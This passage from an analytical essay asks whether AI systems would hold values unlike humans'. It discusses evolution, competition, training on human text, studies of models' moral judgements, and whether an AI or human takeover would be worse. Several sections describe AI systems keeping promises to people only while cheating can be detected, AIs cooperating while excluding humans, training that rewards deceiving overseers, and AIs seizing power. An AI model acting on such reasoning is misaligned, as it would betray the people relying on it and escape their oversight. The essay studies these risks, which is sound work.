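The effect on property could be much larger. In the fruit-tree game, a latecomer does better by yielding because an injury takes 6 points from his payoff and the tree adds only 4. If medicine could reduce the loss from any injury to 2, a latecomer who fought could expect to gain (4 − 2)/2 = 1, and respect for possession would need some other support, such as police. But if people stopped ageing and could still die from violence, they would have more years to lose by fighting.

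**Equality of power.** A person who is certain to win a fight unhurt gains nothing, in these games, by sharing, respecting property or returning favours. Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. Slaveholding societies show that people with ordinary human brains can deny the powerless protections they expect for themselves. Courts and alliances can restore some equality, but only if they are stronger than the strongest individual.

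A rule can also outlast the problem it solved if people keep teaching and enforcing it. Our descendants might change both their brains and their circumstances, and these changes would interact, so nobody could predict the result just by adding their separate effects.

Group loyalty is the rule most likely to survive all four changes, since people who gain by acting together will always need a common plan. But loyalty would do little to keep their other values close to ours, because people can be loyal to almost any set of customs.

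## Without an evolved human brain, would AI values differ more?

Even a heavily modified human descendant would start from a human brain, but an AI system need not start from anything like one. The argument that AI values would therefore differ more comes mainly from Yudkowsky, who thinks AI systems could have almost any goal. The main counterargument is that AI systems would face many of the problems that led humans to develop their values, and might solve them in similar ways.

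### The space of possible minds

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), Yudkowsky called "What will AIs be like?" a trick question because "AI" covers a far larger range of possible minds than "human" does. Humans form a natural class because they share a brain architecture, he wrote, but two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He pictured the possible minds as a sphere in which humanity is a tiny dot, surrounded by a region of enhanced humans and a wider region of whatever enhanced humans might grow into. The rest of the sphere includes stranger AIs.

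Yudkowsky supported this picture by counting possible minds. If a trillion bits are enough to specify a mind, there are about 2 to the power of a trillion possible minds. Each one is a chance for a claim about all minds to be false, or for a claim that at least one mind has some property to be true. He drew the modest conclusion that people should avoid generalising about all minds, which applies equally to the claims that every AI would be kind and that none would.

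Counting possibilities does not show which of them are likely. Nearly all strings of 1,000 letters are gibberish, but people rarely write gibberish. Forecasting AI values requires knowing which designs developers are likely to arrive at. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still sometimes argue by counting in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write that most possible minds do not value a future with many different kinds of minds in it.

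The 2008 essays argue that AI designs can vary more than human brains. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky relied on the recombination argument, which he said in the comments does not apply to things that people design. But he assumed that values vary with designs, and that link is weak at best. Slaveholders and abolitionists disagreed about slavery despite having the same kind of brain. Horses and chimpanzees, whose brains differ a great deal, both preferred a generous human to a selfish one.

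Yudkowsky's design-space essay doesn't specify which details of a brain two minds must share to have similar values, and readers raised related problems in the comments. Phil Goetz agreed that the range of possible minds is very large but rejected one of Yudkowsky's examples, an enzyme that people share with plants and bacteria. He pointed out that every English document contains the word "the", but that does not make *Hamlet* similar to a restaurant menu. Another reader asked where cats belong, since they have many of the same brain parts as humans.

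### Why human kindness may depend on human brains

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares supply part of the missing link with a guess about why people wince when someone else drops a rock on their own toe. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and because their brains worked in the same way, each could use their own brain as a model of someone else's. But imagining another person's pain also made them feel some of it.

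People can use their own experience of pain to predict how someone else will react to a stubbed toe. An AI system has no toes or pain nerves, so it has to learn how people react without that experience to draw on. Developers train such systems largely by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a system's internal numbers to improve its performance. The resulting system might predict a wince perfectly without feeling any sympathy, much as people with psychopathic traits can know moral rules without caring about them.

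Yudkowsky and Soares also think that human kindness is broad because evolution was imprecise, so friendship, romantic love and family love blurred into general goodwill. They imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before living in large groups and could tell a relative sharing 50% of their origins from one sharing 12.5% (the figures for siblings and cousins in Hamilton's rule). Such aliens might help relatives in exact proportion and make explicit bargains with everyone else. In *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a second run of primate evolution might not produce kindness again.

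This is a better argument than counting possible minds, because it describes how a feature of the brain could produce a value. It is still a guess, and its proponents say the real explanation is probably more complicated. Two copies of the same AI system could be an exception, since they would share a design and each could use itself as a model of the other. If the guess is right, AI systems might develop something like empathy for one another without having any for us.

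### Doing the same work without the same drives

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system could do what human drives do for us without acquiring those drives. Almost any agent needs to find things out, they say, but it can do so by calculating what information is worth, without being curious.

Suppose an odd patch of ground has a 1-in-500 chance of having something worth $1,000 buried in it, and digging costs $1. The expected gain is $1,000/500 − $1 = $1, so even an agent with no curiosity should dig. If digging cost $3, that agent should walk on, though a curious person might still want to look.

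Yudkowsky and Soares treat boredom in the same way. An AI that wanted only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake might use up a galaxy trying recipes, never repeating one, and then make the best one for ever. It would explore more than any human has, but only while it expected to find a better cheesecake. They think that friendship and honour, too, are just one way of achieving things that an AI could achieve by other means.

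They think calculation is the most likely method for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, but they are not certain. They also imagine an AI that likes economical computer code because this helped it in training, and that keeps liking it when this no longer helps. So they accept that an AI could have drives that outlast their purpose, as people do, but they doubt that those drives would resemble ours.

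### Competition as a source of values

The researcher Beren Millidge thinks human values are not arbitrary, because competition produced them and could produce similar ones again. He made this case in a December 2025 talk, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). His argument applies to a future with many competing AI systems. He agrees that a single system with power over everyone could have any values.

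Millidge was responding to a fear, which he attributes to the writer Scott Alexander, that harsh enough competition might remove every value except growth, because caring about anything else is a handicap. Millidge replies that living things have always competed harshly without all becoming alike. Even plankton, which live on the same sunlight in much the same water, remain diverse. Species stay different because energy spent on one ability is not available for another, each extra improvement tends to bring less benefit, and each new species creates openings for others.

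He emphasizes frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy does worse as it becomes more common. When one species spreads, its rivals gain more from evolving ways to counter it, which erodes its advantage. The fruit-tree game described earlier works similarly. If 10% of people fight, fighters average 3.5 points and those who yield average 1.8. If 90% fight, fighters average −0.5 and those who yield 0.2, so neither strategy can take over completely. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay about human psychological unity used the same mechanism to argue that lasting differences between people's brains are possible too.

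Frequency-dependent selection is a good reason to doubt that all AI systems would become identical, but it preserves variety without ensuring kindness. In the fruit-tree game, for example, two thirds of the population end up fighting.

Millidge also argues that competition favours whatever holds groups together, because people who form a group can defeat individuals who fight alone. Affection and friendship give an animal partners who will help it in trouble. Anger leads it to punish cheats, and envy works against large differences in power. Play and curiosity make animals explore. Many animals seem to have versions of these drives, so Millidge doubts that the drives are specifically human.

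The animal evidence is weaker than it looks, because Galton's problem applies to species as well as societies. Dogs and people may both show affection because they inherited the capacity from a common mammalian ancestor. Insects that evolved cooperation separately would be a better test, and it is very unclear whether ants feel affection.

Millidge thinks human cultures then turned these drives into explicit values such as duty and justice. A rule like "thou shalt not steal" saves people from working out each time whether stealing would benefit them. He lists six conditions under which such values develop, and several ways AI systems might not meet them.

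| Condition | Why it matters | What may differ for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any one member | One system might become stronger than all the others combined |
| Gains from cooperation | Agents have a reason to trade | Systems that each pursue a single goal may have little to offer one another |
| A risk of cheating | Many values exist to prevent it | Systems that can read one another's internal states might make cheating impossible |
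| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Systems would probably remember more than people do |
| Communication | Agents can make agreements | Systems could share information much faster than people can |
| Limited computing power | Agents need simple rules | Systems might calculate the best moment to cheat instead |

Better memory and communication would help AI systems cooperate, perhaps far more than humans do. But Millidge recognises that cooperation could become so easy to secure or calculate that systems would no longer need anything like human values to maintain it.

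### What critics replied

Several replies to *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* accept that AI systems may cooperate but deny that this would preserve what people care about. One commenter distinguished caring about friendship for its own sake from acting friendly to get something else. As an example of valuing something only for its usefulness, the commenter described using one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switching as soon as someone suggested a better one. An agent could drop strategic friendliness just as easily once it stopped being useful, while an innate drive is much harder to drop.

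Millidge's account of rules as shortcuts has a serious problem. Limited computing power explains why an agent would follow a rule without thinking it through every time, but not why the agent would keep following the rule after noticing that doing so no longer benefited it.

How much AI values differ from human ones therefore depends largely on whether training gives AI systems drives or only habits. Evolution gave our ancestors social drives long before they could question them. Training might do something similar, or it might produce an agent that reconsiders everything it does. A critic in a discussion of *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* points out that training also differs from natural selection because developers can train for the behaviour they want. That could make AI systems kinder than competition alone would, or just different.

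An AI system that gets more computer chips can also run more copies of itself, so it has less need of partners with goals of their own. Systems could merge as well. Suppose one system has 99% of the bargaining power and aims to make paper clips, while another has 1% and aims to make staples. They could form a single system that gives 99% of its weight to paper clips and 1% to staples. Millidge had suggested that a merged mind would need values that appealed to everyone who joined. In this example, both systems might gain from the merger even though neither has a goal that a human would recognise as a value.

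Even if AI systems developed trust and affection, they might reserve them for each other. One commenter compared such systems to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, and said that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another pointed to how humans, who cooperate with one another, have treated other animals. Millidge appears to have replied, agreeing that competition does not always produce goodness and that cooperation "doesn't have to involve humans".

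Thompson (2025) is more optimistic about how AI systems would treat people. He uses an economic model to argue that even a purely acquisitive superintelligence would often have reasons not to take everything. If people could flee to a rival system, the systems would compete to treat them better. A system with no rivals would gain from keeping people productive, as a ruler gains from taxing prosperous subjects. A system with no long-term interest in people might still pay for what they produce if they could withhold future output. But these incentives wouldn't make the system care about people. They also depend on people producing something the system wants, so they could disappear if AI could make everything more cheaply.

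### A promise that nobody can check

Suppose two agents have each promised to look after a stranger's goods, and either could gain 10 by selling them. The seller would lose 50 in future business if others found out, which has probability q. The calculating agent cares only about income, so it keeps its promise when 50q > 10, that is, when q > 0.2. The honest agent also has a drive to keep its word, equivalent to 15 in income. It keeps its promise when 50q + 15 > 10, which is true for any q.

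At q = 0.5, both agents keep their promises, and nobody could tell them apart by watching them. If detection becomes impossible, q falls to 0, and the calculating agent sells the goods while the honest one still looks after them. The same happens if everyone can see the theft but nobody is strong enough to punish it, because the loss of 50 disappears.

In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain human honour as an evolutionary shortcut. The rewards of a good reputation come late, so natural selection could more easily produce a distaste for cheating than an instinct to cheat only when it was safe. They think a superintelligence that had promised people a share of the universe would probably lack this distaste and would have no punishment to fear.

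Honour has limits in humans too. If the goods were worth 40, the honest agent would also sell them when nobody could find out, because 40 is more than 15. Yudkowsky and Soares note that European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist.

Competition could also remove honesty from a population even if every honest agent stayed honest. Suppose cheating can't be detected, every agent earns 100 a round from other work, and calculating agents earn another 10 by cheating. If both kinds multiply in proportion to their income, calculating agents would grow from 1% of the population to a majority in 49 rounds. This poses a problem for Millidge's argument, because competition here favours the agents without the drive.

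The outcome could reverse if agents could inspect one another's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares describe FairBot, a program from their institute's research that reads another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are in different programming languages. Among agents like these, a reputation for honesty would not depend on catching cheats in the act. But people cannot read an AI system's mind well enough to make such deals. *Can’t we make the AI promise to be friendly?* concludes that an AI with inhumane goals has no incentive to keep its promises to people if they can't tell which AIs will keep theirs.

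### Would descendants keep the anchor?

The promise example gives some support to the claim that human descendants have an anchor that AI systems lack. Anyone who inherits a human brain is likely to inherit drives that can keep people honest or kind even when it does not benefit them. An AI system would have to get such drives in some other way.

Hanson doubts that the contrast is so large. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would also apply to human descendants changed by selection and culture. If knowing how a mind was shaped barely helps us predict what it will want later, that should be true of these descendants too. He thinks culture already makes human desires quite pliable. His objection is strong against the general claim of unpredictability but weaker against the argument about empathy, since descendants who kept the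 relevant parts of the brain would probably keep the empathy too.

A commenter answered Hanson with an analogy to engines. Random changes to a blueprint will ruin an engine, but engineers who understand it can change it safely. In the same way, people who value joy can deliberately create successors who value it. This is a reasonable defence of carefully designed descendants, but it would apply just as well to carefully designed AI, because in this argument values are preserved by deliberate choice and skill rather than by inheriting a brain.

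Yudkowsky and Soares themselves doubt that having a human brain is enough to keep people caring about outsiders. They think the Christian belief that God made all people played an important role in ending most slavery, and say that nobody has really tested whether a society can keep caring about everyone for a century or two without such a religion. If they are right, our descendants could still have human brains and lose much of their concern for outsiders.

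The evolved human brain probably limits how far values can vary most reliably in descendants who inherit it by ordinary reproduction, because unaided evolution changes brains slowly. Copied brains running on computers would be more like AI systems. They could multiply quickly, merge and edit themselves, and those that deleted a sense of honour that held them back might outcompete the rest.

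## Does training on human text give AI systems human values?

AI systems have no human genes, but they might learn human values from human writing, if the writing contains those values. The leading systems are language models, which developers first train to predict large amounts of text, most of it written by people.

### The case for inheritance through data

Matthew Barnett and Ryan Greenblatt, who both write about AI risk, argued over this question on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2023. The exchange followed a post by Barnett (2023), *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*. Greenblatt guessed that a future run by aliens would have 50–90% of the value of one run by humans, while one run by AI systems that had taken over would have only 10–30%. Barnett found this bizarre because aliens would have evolved without any contact with us, whereas AI systems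 learn from our data and their makers try to align them with us. He compared Greenblatt's view to preferring that aliens take over the universe rather than our own genetically engineered descendants.

Barnett argues that developers do not pick AI systems at random from Yudkowsky's space of possible minds. He expects these systems to share our broad moral concepts but not our exact preferences, and he thinks it highly plausible that their values will differ substantially from ours.

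Greenblatt answered that he was judging only AI systems that had seized power, and that a takeover would be strong evidence that their makers had failed to give them the intended values. He also doubted that human text would remain the main influence. He imagined a system that learns from the equivalent of 100 million years of poor-quality web text and machine-generated data, and is then rewarded for results, including those it gets by tricking its overseers. Barnett replied that evolution and culture reward deception too, and that people often hide their motives.

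Another objection is that human descendants would inherit our brains as well as our writing. Even if text passes on a great deal, they would have a link to present values that AI systems lack.

### What each stage of training could pass on

In the first stage, called pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word. Suppose 90% of sentences that begin "Lying to a friend is" continue with "wrong" and 10% with "easy". If the model gives "wrong" a probability of p, its average penalty is

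−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

If people write a particular word 90% of the time in some context, a language model's expected loss in pretraining is lowest when it gives that word a probability of 0.9. The model therefore does best by matching how often people write each word, and it has to predict the writing of both liars and honest people. Learning what people value helps it do this, but favouring one writer's values over another's has no obvious benefit.

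In the second stage, post-training, developers reward the model according to people's ratings, written principles or success at a task, which makes responses that earn more reward more likely. One common method ideally multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in reward and β controls how closely the model must stick to what it learned in pretraining. If β is 0.25 and "wrong" earns 1 more unit of reward than "easy", the odds of "wrong" would rise from 9 to 1 to about 490 to 1. If "easy" earns 1 more unit instead, it would become about six times as likely as "wrong". Post-training can therefore strengthen or reverse a tendency that came from human text.

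*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, could be read from models' internal states. This suggests that models can form moral concepts without being explicitly taught them. Post-training seems to matter more for how models behave. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different companies and generations varied in how much they cooperated in games, although differences in training data could also contribute to this.

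### Do models know how morals differ between countries?

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with World Values Survey answers from 55 countries about 19 acts, such as divorce and cheating on taxes. It measured the probability each model gave to a sentence like "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" compared with its opposite. On a scale from −1 to 1, scores varied much less in the models (variance 0.004 to 0.021) than in the survey (0.075). The models' scores also rated the acts as more acceptable, with averages between 0.10 and 0.47, compared with −0.58 in the survey.

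These were small models, the largest with 774 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). A second study by some of the same researchers, *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), included larger ones. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the surveys much more strongly than most older models' ratings did. But large, post-trained models did not always do well. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.44 with the World Values Survey, while a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, also post-trained to follow instructions, had one of only 0.04.

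Newer models contain some knowledge of cultural differences. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared the distances between 43 countries in models' internal states with the countries' differences in the World Values Survey. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, while geographic distance alone had a correlation of 0.25 with the survey differences.

The errors are also uneven. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of moral norms in 48 nations with surveys of 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped others, especially in the Middle East. An abstract of the same research, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, reports that GPT models overestimated how much people care about suffering and underestimated how much they care about purity. Purity is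 the moral foundation that varies most between nations, so a model that underestimates it will tend to make human values look more uniform than they are.

### Do a model's own judgements change with the language?

A model that can describe what Egyptians think may not judge as an Egyptian would. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave 13 open models the same dilemmas in six languages and asked whether an act was permissible. They also used dilemmas that speakers of each language had judged. On these, the models' agreement with the local majority, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

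The models' explanations varied less across languages than their verdicts did. Reasoning about consequences was most common in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duty was. Only about 3% of the wording in more than 26,000 responses matched training text exactly, so the models were mostly not reproducing memorized text. Farid and colleagues conclude that changing the language changes a model's judgements more than the moral abstractions it applies. The evidence on ethical frameworks comes from only one of the 13 models, Qwen-3.5-27B. Another model classified the explanations, although an expert's labels for 40 of them were similar. The low score in Hindi may also partly reflect the models' weaker command of Hindi.

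A further experiment, in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026), had nine models read dilemmas in English or Chinese and reason in either language. Changing the language of reasoning shifted the rate of condemnation by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for the language of the dilemma. In a broader test, 13 models were also more lenient than people, blaming the narrator in 39.6% of cases from an American-based web forum where users had blamed the narrator in 53.6%. Models tend to side with whoever is talking to them, which may explain some of the leniency.

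Post-training may hide some of the differences between languages. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked six leading models about bribery, tax evasion and similar acts in nine languages. Compared with answers to ordinary personal dilemmas, answers varied no more between languages when the questions named the problem openly, but significantly more when they only implied it. Powdthavee suggests that models learn in post-training to recognise certain words and give a standard answer, while the text in each language still carries traces of its speakers' experience with corrupt or reliable governments. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, since the main planned comparison, between implied and open wording, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

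If most human text came from one culture, models would inherit mainly that culture's values. Powdthavee cites work by Haslett and colleagues, who found that even Chinese-made models gave moral answers in Mandarin that were closer to those of Western populations than to those of Chinese people. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) also found that one model's answers changed with the language but did not preserve the moral differences between countries. "Human values" is therefore too broad a term for what these models express.

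### What do current models put first?

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compared the values reflected in the alternatives that people and models proposed to the two options in a dilemma. The table gives the share of alternatives that reflected each of seven values.

| Value | People | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 20.0% | 22.7% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
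| Protection | 20.0% | 22.7% | 11.3% | 14.7% |
| Truthfulness | 11.3% | 6.7% | 14.7% | 7.3% |
| Care | 10.0% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 13.3% |
| Cooperation | 7.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| Freedom | 6.0% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Respect | 1.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 7.3% |

Justice ranked first or joint first for people and for all three models. Respect showed the largest proportional difference, appearing at least five times as often in the models' alternatives as in people's.

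Models diverge from people more when people disagree among themselves. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models and 150 people chose between patients who needed a transplant. When more than 90% of people agreed, the models usually made the same choice. In several contested cases, most models chose a different patient from the one most people chose. For example, people were willing to weigh a patient's serious crimes against having children to support, but models often refused to. Pires, Samson and colleagues found a similar pattern in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025). Models agreed on how to judge conduct towards people with good reputations, but differed on conduct towards people with bad ones.

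The closest thing to a test of the seven cooperative rules is Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Value Benchmarks*. Twelve models and 35 people sorted 140 moral statements by priority into nine columns, each with a fixed number of places, so they could not put everything first. Similarity to the human pattern varied a good deal between model families, and a model with a high overall score could still differ from people in particular areas. Zheng and colleagues labelled the statements by the kind of cooperation they involve but organised their detailed comparisons around Schwartz's values, so the study does not show how models rank the seven rules. *MoVa* (2025) covers all seven, but its task is to recognise them in text, which requires only knowledge of them.

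The most informative evidence concerns the rule of helping kin. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, about someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The models predicted that people would often shield those close to them. But they typically judged reporting the crime to be right in more than 90% of cases, whereas Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The models' answers about what they would do themselves were closer to their view of what was right than to their prediction about people.

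*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also found that many models gave less weight to close relationships than people do. This gives some support to the view that inherited brains matter, because care for kin is the value that biological inheritance explains best. Human text describes family loyalty in great detail, and the models have clearly learned about it, but they do not adopt it to the same degree as people. However, post-training may have caused this difference by rewarding impartial answers, and models also have no relatives to protect.

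### Is there a stable ranking at all?

Any claim about a model's moral priorities assumes that the model ranks some values above others. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested this by asking five models which of two moral violations was worse. If a model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, disloyalty worse than desecration, and desecration worse than cruelty, no ranking can describe its choices.

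Each model judged 12 sets of violations, for a total of 60. In 36 sets, a single ranking predicted the model's more likely answer for every pair. In only 8 sets, the model followed a ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with 10 of its 12 sets passing the easier test and 6 passing the harder one.

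When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people also put those two at the extremes. But the average can describe a preference the model never showed. If a model calls disloyalty the worse act 90% of the time in one order and 20% in the other, the average is 55%, which looks like a slight preference even though the model had a strong preference in each order, in opposite directions.

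The models had to answer immediately, and they might have been more consistent if they had reasoned first. People's moral choices also depend on the order of the options. Still, much of the apparent resemblance between models' priorities and ours may come from averaging.

### Knowing a rule and acting on it

All of these tests measure models' verbal responses. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which models' descriptions of their own values did not predict their later judgements, let alone their actions.

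The last round of a repeated game is a better test, because the other player can no longer reward cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Anthropic's leading models still cooperated most of the time in the final round, while only 10–20% of people typically do. Their written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit. This is consistent with post-training having taught the models to pursue cooperation for its own sake, but the games had no real stakes, and the models may just have continued a pattern from earlier rounds.

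Instructions may also outweigh moral considerations that a model recognises. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, some stories included an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger. Changing the other details of these stories greatly shifted people's judgements but barely changed the models'. The researchers think this likely reflects post-training that rewards following instructions. Because the models were only judging stories, the results do not show what a model would do if given such an order itself.

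### Two kinds of inheritance

Genes and text differ in how faithfully they pass things on and how easily something else can overwrite them.

| | Genes | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| How copying works | Each child gets a random half of each parent's genes | A model learns patterns from a vast collection of writing, and developers can then copy the finished model exactly |
| What can overwrite the inheritance | Natural selection, chance, migration or deliberate editing | Post-training, new instructions or direct changes to the model's internal states |
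| How quickly | Over thousands of years without intervention, or in one generation with editing | Between one version and the next, or within a single conversation |
| How many minds change at once | One child at a time | Every copy of the retrained model |

Akbari and colleagues found genetic shifts that built up over thousands of years. Today's kind of language model is less than a decade old, yet *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* already reports differences in cooperation between model generations.

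A model's behaviour can also change without retraining. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) asked models to play a person who had received €30 by mistake and could return all, half or none of it. Reading about the person's unrelated good or bad deeds changed the models' choices. Past conduct influences people's choices too, so this sensitivity does not make the models especially unlike people. But La Cava and Tagarelli then adjusted the models' internal states directly, with a precision nobody can yet achieve with a person's conscience. This moved the choices in either direction and had a stronger effect than the stories did.

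Human values can also change much faster than genes, as the end of legal slavery showed. But genes preserve dispositions such as attachment to kin, which can survive a change in norms and influence the norms that follow. An AI model may have no separate layer of dispositions like this, because post-training changes the same internal numbers that store what the model learned from human text. Developers could train a new model on the original text, but they would have to choose to do so. If more of the available writing came from AI systems, later models would learn more from earlier models and less from people.

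Exact copying gives AI systems one advantage as carriers of values. A stored model does not mutate, so someone could in principle preserve its dispositions for 10,000 years more faithfully than any human lineage could. The copy would also preserve its faults, including any its makers had not noticed.

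## Would values held in place by evolution be good ones?

Human descendants, like copied AI models, could inherit faults. If an evolved brain anchors their values, it keeps them close to ours whether or not ours are the values people ought to have. A society that had kept every value common in 1700 would still allow slavery.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a value good. If moral realists are right, present values could be far from the moral truth. On other views, the standard comes from people's own attitudes, perhaps corrected for ignorance and bad reasoning, so staying close to present values is safer. But people can still fall short of their own standards, as when someone wishes they were less vengeful.

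### What the anchor would preserve

The seven cooperative rules cover some things many people would rather lose, such as revenge, obedience to superiors and favouring one's own group. Respect for property has also protected slaveholders. Even fairness depends partly on strength in the theory of Curry and colleagues, because one way to settle a dispute is to divide the goods in proportion to each side's bargaining power, which produces equal shares only if both sides are equally powerful.

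Favouring one's own group seems to be especially widespread. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, asked 18,411 people to play a game 12 times, each time with a different partner. Each player had 10 units of money and could give some to the partner, who would receive double. If both gave everything, each would end up with 20. Some partners were from the player's own nation, some were from another, and some were of unknown nationality.

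In all 42 nations, people gave more to compatriots than to the other partners, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. Its size was not related to religion, the rule of law or the cultural distance between nations, and it was about the same whether or not players expected their choices to become public.

The preference for compatriots was small, at 0.22 standard deviations overall, and on average people gave away about 41% of their money. Most played for hypothetical money, though real payments made no difference in the three nations where Romano and colleagues tested them. The players seemed to want to help compatriots rather than hurt foreigners. Nations are also too recent for people to have evolved a fondness for them. People may instead inherit a readiness to favour whatever group they belong to, which does not determine how large that group can be.

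Evolution could also prevent improvement by holding our values in place. If the "evoconservatives" described earlier are right, the brain that stops our descendants from becoming indifferent to their families would also stop them from caring about everyone. Buchanan and Powell reject this view, but Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, argues that even they concede too much to it. Our inherited brain did not prevent slavery, but the end of legal slavery suggests that it leaves considerable room for improvement.

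### Would a human ruler be better than an AI one?

Tom Davidson compared evolved values with trained ones in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He asked whether it would be worse for an AI system to seize control of the world or for a person to do so with AI's help.

Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, because they helped some of our ancestors to reproduce. People also learn from experience that selfishness can benefit them. Others try to punish it, but they can't read minds or watch everyone constantly. Developers have more control over AI systems, because they can choose which behaviour to reward and can monitor a system's actions and even some of its thinking. Davidson therefore expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. He accepts that developers might accidentally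 reward systems for deceiving them, especially once the systems are more capable than people.

Readers of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, raised several objections. One pointed out that people talk more nicely than they act, and expected AI systems to do the same once they faced similar temptations. Another argued that AI systems often learn a goal their trainers didn't intend. For example, a system meant to identify tumours might learn to identify rulers instead, presumably because doctors often photograph tumours beside a ruler.

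Even if AI systems are better on average, one that seizes power is unlikely to be average. Davidson illustrated this with a graph, and an example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose we could score agents on how good their values are, and the scores for humans and for AI systems each followed a bell curve. AI systems have a higher average but a much wider spread, partly because we know less about what values they will have. Suppose also that only agents scoring below −2 seize power.

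| | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 1 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 1 | 3 |
| Share scoring below −2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Average score of those below −2 | −2.4 | −3.6 |

The AI systems that seize power are worse than the humans who do, even though AI systems are better in general. This would still be true if the AI systems' spread were 1.5, when those below the cut-off would average −2.6. If the spreads were equal, the AI systems below the cut-off would be slightly better than the humans.

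Davidson thinks the cut-off in his graph is misleading, because seizing power is stronger evidence about an agent's restraint than about its goals. By restraint he means an inclination to cooperate and to respect property, law and other people's freedom. An agent without restraint might seize power to pursue excellent goals. Greenblatt treated an AI takeover as strong evidence that developers had failed to give the system the values they intended. Davidson thinks it would be weaker evidence, because making a system accept human control might be harder than giving it good goals.

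To include this point in the model, suppose the same shares of humans and AI systems seize power as before, but they are now the ones with the least restraint. Let ρ be the correlation between restraint and the goodness of an agent's other values. If both follow bell curves, the average score of those who seize power is −2.4ρ for humans and 1 − 4.6ρ for AI systems. When ρ is 1, these match the averages in the table. When ρ is 0.3, the averages are −0.7 for humans and −0.4 for AI systems, so the AI systems are better. The two averages are equal when ρ is about 0.45.

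The correlation could also be higher for humans. Davidson suspects that a person willing to take over the world would probably be self-obsessed and callous, and notes that people sometimes act from sadism or revenge. Developers have little reason to train these motives into AI systems. On the other hand, a ruler with secure power and great wealth would have less to gain from mistreating people.

Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad, but he worries about how developers will train future systems. If most of the training consists of automated tasks such as programming, it may produce drives to work quickly and write tidy code. A system with these drives might waste much of the future without being cruel.

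One LessWrong reader concluded from the same arguments that a human takeover would probably be better. Another pointed out that hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, since most of what people want beyond physical needs comes from other people. A third doubted that this would restrain an absolute ruler, who might prefer AI companions.

Nobody knows the real averages, spreads or correlations, so we can't use the model to work out which takeover would be worse. Someone defending evolved values could mean that the very worst values are less likely or that values are better on average. In the model, an anchor supports only the first claim, because it narrows the spread of values without raising the average.

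### Small differences taken to extremes

Even if evolution kept values within a narrow range, that might not be enough to make them good. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future missing just one part of it could be worthless. For example, descendants who could not feel bored might replay a single perfect experience for ever.

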